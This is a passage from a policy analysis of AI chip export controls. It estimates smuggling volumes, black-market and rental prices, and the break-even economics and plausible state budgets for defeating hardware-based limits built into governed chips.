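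Epoch AI blended two estimates. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations, adds an allowance for undetected cases, and arrives at about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles and arrives at about 700,000. Both depend heavily on guesses, such as the assumption that roughly a quarter of diverted computing comes to light, which Epoch AI based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's figure of 169,000 chips is close to the 140,000 that CNAS (2025) estimated, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI modelled its dealer estimate on CNAS's work.

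The largest prosecution involves the American server maker Super Micro. US authorities arrested its co-founder in March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. He and two colleagues allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through Taiwan and South-East Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to get past audits. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though it implies that much more arrived there. Days later, the authorities arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

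Penalties have been small compared with the value of the trade. Fortune (2026) reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling chip technology to China, most of it from two cases about chipmaking equipment and design software. The penalties also fall on the sellers, so a state that buys smuggled chips pays for enforcement only through higher prices.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and formerly a large Nvidia customer, had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped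 selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Huang had strong reason to play down the problem, so his admission is good evidence that chips are smuggled, but little evidence of how many. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he told the senators Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is also investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By Epoch AI's count, it imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia later found at Megaspeed's sites.

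Prices have risen sharply in 2026. The table compares resale prices in China with what the same equipment cost elsewhere. The first two rows are cases in Epoch AI's database. The June figures come from 快科技, and the September and November figures come from the Washington Post, as relayed by Shalev (2026) in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*.

| Date | Equipment | Normal price | Price in China | Ratio |
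|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 4,800 chips from one broker | $180 million | $230 million | 1.3 |
| 2024–25 | About 2,000 chips from another | $50 million | $103 million | 2.1 |
| June 2026 | Server with eight B300 chips | $400,000 | $1.1 million | 2.8 |
| September 2026 | The same | $500,000–600,000 | $2 million | 3–4 |
| November 2026 | The same | $500,000–600,000 | $3–3.4 million | 5–6 |

The November figures are asking prices from market stalls and may not apply to large orders. One Shenzhen reseller said the B300 servers had sold out and buyers had to take older chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方 2026). A government that wanted 100,000 of the chips could not reliably estimate the total cost by multiplying one stall's price.

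The chips in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and Epoch AI says that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times as high. At those resale prices, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost Chinese buyers roughly $18–23 billion up to the end of 2025, including $6–12 billion extra because of the controls. The total is probably more than the EUV project has cost. But it came from many buyers, most of them probably companies that expected to earn the money back, so it doesn't show what a government would spend on one operation.

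### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. American controls applied to where a chip went, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these arrangements by August 2026. By mid-November, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026), Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent more capacity before Washington could stop them.

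Under a rule the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November, a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

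Renting chips is much cheaper than buying them on the black market. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November, or about $63,000 for a year of continuous use. A smuggled one cost $375,000 or more at that month's asking prices. The table shows what 100,000 B300s would cost by each route.

| Route | Cost of 100,000 B300 chips |
|---|---|
| Buying at the US price | $6–7.5 billion |
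| Renting for three years at the US hourly price | $19 billion |
| Buying at the November black-market price | $38–43 billion |

The last figure assumes the black market could supply that many chips, which it probably could not. The rental figure is likely too high, because long contracts usually cost less than renting by the hour.

Prices since the rule suggest that buyers treat the routes as substitutes. According to 方, the cost of renting a B300 inside China rose by nearly 10 percent between mid-November and early December, while the American rental price had been falling. For a designer of governed chips, this means each route a government closes raises what an attacker could rationally spend on the others.

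Renting chips would suit a state poorly if it were planning secret military work or a training run that a treaty forbids. The owner of the data centre can cut off a customer, and a foreign government can order it to do so.

### Chinese chips and waiting

Making chips at home avoids foreign suppliers but is slow. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

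SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about die production. It calculates that China's most advanced factories could produce tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But a finished AI chip also needs fast memory, which China is short of. An Epoch AI analysis concludes that Huawei will not close the gap this decade even if it keeps to its plans and China's memory makers meet their targets.

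China's large technology companies are nevertheless moving their 2027 budgets towards domestic chips. Domestic production sets no useful limit on what an attack is worth to a state that needs computing within two years. It may be the better investment for a state that can wait ten years, because that state would not have to break a new design with every generation of chips.

Waiting for a change of policy can be cheaper still. After months of restrictions, Nvidia had resumed small legal shipments to China by early September 2026, under tight conditions (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*). President Trump has suggested that the United States might allow sales of its Blackwell chips, which include the B300, within two or three years. A state that spent three years and a billion dollars on an attack could therefore finish just as the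 same chips became legal to buy.

These comparisons all reflect today's conditions, in which smuggled chips are not governed. If every new advanced chip had the same built-in limits, a buyer would still have to break a smuggled chip before using it freely. The only alternatives would be older chips and domestic ones. The ceiling on a budget for breaking chips would therefore rise, possibly by a lot, so today's prices may understate what an attack would be worth under a treaty that worked.

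### How many chips make an attack worthwhile

The cost of an attack has two parts. The one-off cost is what it takes to develop a method, and the per-chip cost is what it takes to apply the method to each further chip. In an invented example, developing the attack costs $1 billion and applying it costs $2,000 per chip. Each unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to the attacker, so every chip contributes $28,000 towards the $1 billion:

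break-even number = one-off cost ÷ (value per chip − per-chip cost)

$1 billion ÷ $28,000 ≈ 35,700 chips

If each chip is worth $30,000, the attack pays only above about 35,700 chips. That value is close to the original price of the chips in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 each. But a state that sees computing as a matter of security might value each chip at $150,000, five times as much. Each chip would then contribute $148,000, and the attack would pay above about 6,800 chips.

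That fivefold increase is no larger than the black-market mark-up. At the November asking price of $375,000 per chip, about 2,700 chips would be enough to justify a one-off cost of $1 billion. A leading AI company now uses hundreds of thousands of chips, so if a method works cheaply on every copy of a chip, that cost will not deter a state that wants to compete at that level. Even a one-off cost of $10 billion would be worth paying for more than about 68,000 chips at $150,000 each.

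The result is very different if every chip needs separate work. The table keeps the one-off cost at $1 billion and varies only the per-chip cost.

| Per-chip cost | Break-even if a chip is worth $30,000 | Break-even if a chip is worth $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 35,700 chips | 6,800 chips |
| $20,000 | 100,000 chips | 7,700 chips |
| $40,000 | Never | 9,100 chips |

At $40,000 per chip, a buyer who values each chip at $30,000 loses money on every one, however many there are. This applies the commercial rule to each chip separately, and it works well against companies. It barely affects the state in the right-hand column, which needs only a third more chips than before.

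Time may be a bigger obstacle for a state. If a team needs a day for each chip, one team would take 98 years to unlock 35,700 chips, and it would take about 100 teams to finish within a year. Failed attempts add to the problem. If the work destroys half the chips, the attacker in the first example would have to try about 77,000 to break even, not counting what the ruined chips were worth while locked.

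Petrie and Aarne divide attacks along similar lines. Their design has to block non-invasive attacks because these could spread across many devices, while the enclosure has to deal with invasive ones. A large state could afford to work through even 100,000 chips one by one. At $40,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $400 million and 100,000 would cost $4 billion, about as much as the upper estimate for the EUV project. Ansari claims that attacking thousands of chips this way is economically implausible even for very capable attackers, but the claim is more convincing if it is about finding enough skilled people to do the work before the chips are obsolete.

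### Objections to the historical comparison

People remember the Manhattan Project partly because it worked, so a list of famous programmes will overstate how much states spend and how often they succeed. Including Libya and Iraq corrects some of the bias about success. The bias about spending remains, because a government that decided against a programme after considering its likely cost usually leaves no accounts to study. This is a serious problem for forecasting what a typical state will do, but it matters less to a designer who wants to know what a determined state might do.

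Most of the money in the big programmes went on factories, which an attacker might not need. Los Alamos, whose work most resembled breaking a chip, took only about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. This is the best reason not to use full programme costs as estimates of an attacker's budget, but it assumes that the attack needs only a laboratory. A state that had to open hundreds of thousands of chips individually would need something like a factory, with production lines and a large trained workforce, and the full programme costs would become relevant again.

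Time and rare skills are also hard to buy. Libya had equipment it could not use, and China has gone without EUV for seven years despite heavy spending, which suggests that beyond some point a larger budget stops helping an attacker. But states have managed to hire some specialists. China recruited former ASML engineers with signing bonuses, and Iraq found German centrifuge specialists. Many companies employ people who take chips apart to look for faults, so the skills needed to attack a governed chip are probably easier to hire than the skills needed to make EUV mirrors. Time is a harder constraint to overcome, because AI chips go out of date so quickly.

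Another difficulty is that intelligence agencies do not receive a fixed share of GDP. An attack on governed chips would probably start as one project among many, and even the large Soviet fund for acquiring Western technology came to less than $1 million for each project that benefited. A project can gain priority, as the American atomic bomb did between 1940 and 1942, but that took a war and the president's personal support. A designer should therefore assume an agency's budget in ordinary times, and a national budget only if the chip's limits would stop something that a head of government badly wants.

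Finally, an attacker who gets caught may face retaliation. The November rule on renting allows the United States to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. A state that saw a one-in-four chance of losing $8 billion in trade should subtract $2 billion from what the attack is worth. But the threat has to be believable. The United States waived its sanctions on Pakistan for most of the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A state that has already openly withdrawn from a treaty may also have little more to lose from retaliation.

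### Three planning budgets

These objections rule out applying the Manhattan Project's share of GDP directly to chips, but they don't justify assuming that a state will spend only what a criminal group would. The budgets below cover new spending on one attack and exclude laboratories the state already has. The last column assumes that each chip is worth $150,000 once unlocked and costs $2,000 to unlock under the low and middle budgets, or $40,000 under the high one.

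| Budget | Total | Closest cases | Main assumptions | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $100 million | Soviet and East German technology theft, Chinese recruitment of ASML staff | Secret agency project, other routes still open | 680 chips |
| Middle | $3 billion | China's EUV project, Pakistan's weapons effort | National priority, one method works on all chips | 20,300 chips |
| High | $20 billion | Manhattan Project | Open attack in a crisis, other routes mostly closed, separate work on each chip | 45,500 chips |

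The low budget would pay for 200 specialists for two and a half years, at $200,000 a year each including equipment. Petrie and Aarne suggested a figure of hundreds of specialists for a state cheating in secret. The budget is generous by the standards of past espionage, at about ten times the value of the material the Stasi gave Zeiss and more than China would have paid in signing bonuses for a hundred ASML engineers. As long as a state can still rent or smuggle chips, it has little reason to spend much more on breaking them.

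The middle budget of $3 billion would pay for 3,000 people at $250,000 a year for four years. China's EUV machine reportedly employs as many people, though at a lower cost per person. RAND assumes a budget of $1 billion, a third as much, for its most capable attacker. The middle budget is for a state that has its own semiconductor laboratories and whose leaders follow the project closely. It would be too small to notice in the national accounts of the United States or China. A country with a $400 billion economy could raise the money in two to four years if it spent the same share of GDP as Pakistan did on its bomb, but it would have more trouble finding the people.

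The high budget of $20 billion allows $5 billion for trying several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did, and $15 billion for applying the result to 375,000 chips at $40,000 each. To finish within a year, the state would need about 1,000 teams, each opening one chip a day. The total is less than the Manhattan Project cost. Spread over three years, it would be about 0.03 percent of GDP a year in a $20 trillion economy, less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. It is also close to what Chinese buyers may have paid for smuggled chips through 2025. A state in a severe crisis might be willing to pay more, but it would probably run short of skilled people and of chips to unlock before it ran short of money.

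Each total could be two or three times higher or lower. The choice of budget matters more, because the middle one is 30 times the low one. That choice depends mainly on what the chip is for. The low budget is a reasonable test for a chip that only reports its location to help enforce export controls, since a state that finds the chip too hard to break can still turn to other suppliers. A chip that enforces a treaty limit on training should withstand attacks funded with at least the middle budget. The high budget becomes relevant if the treaty covers nearly all advanced chips, because breaking them may then be a state's only quick way to get the computing it wants.
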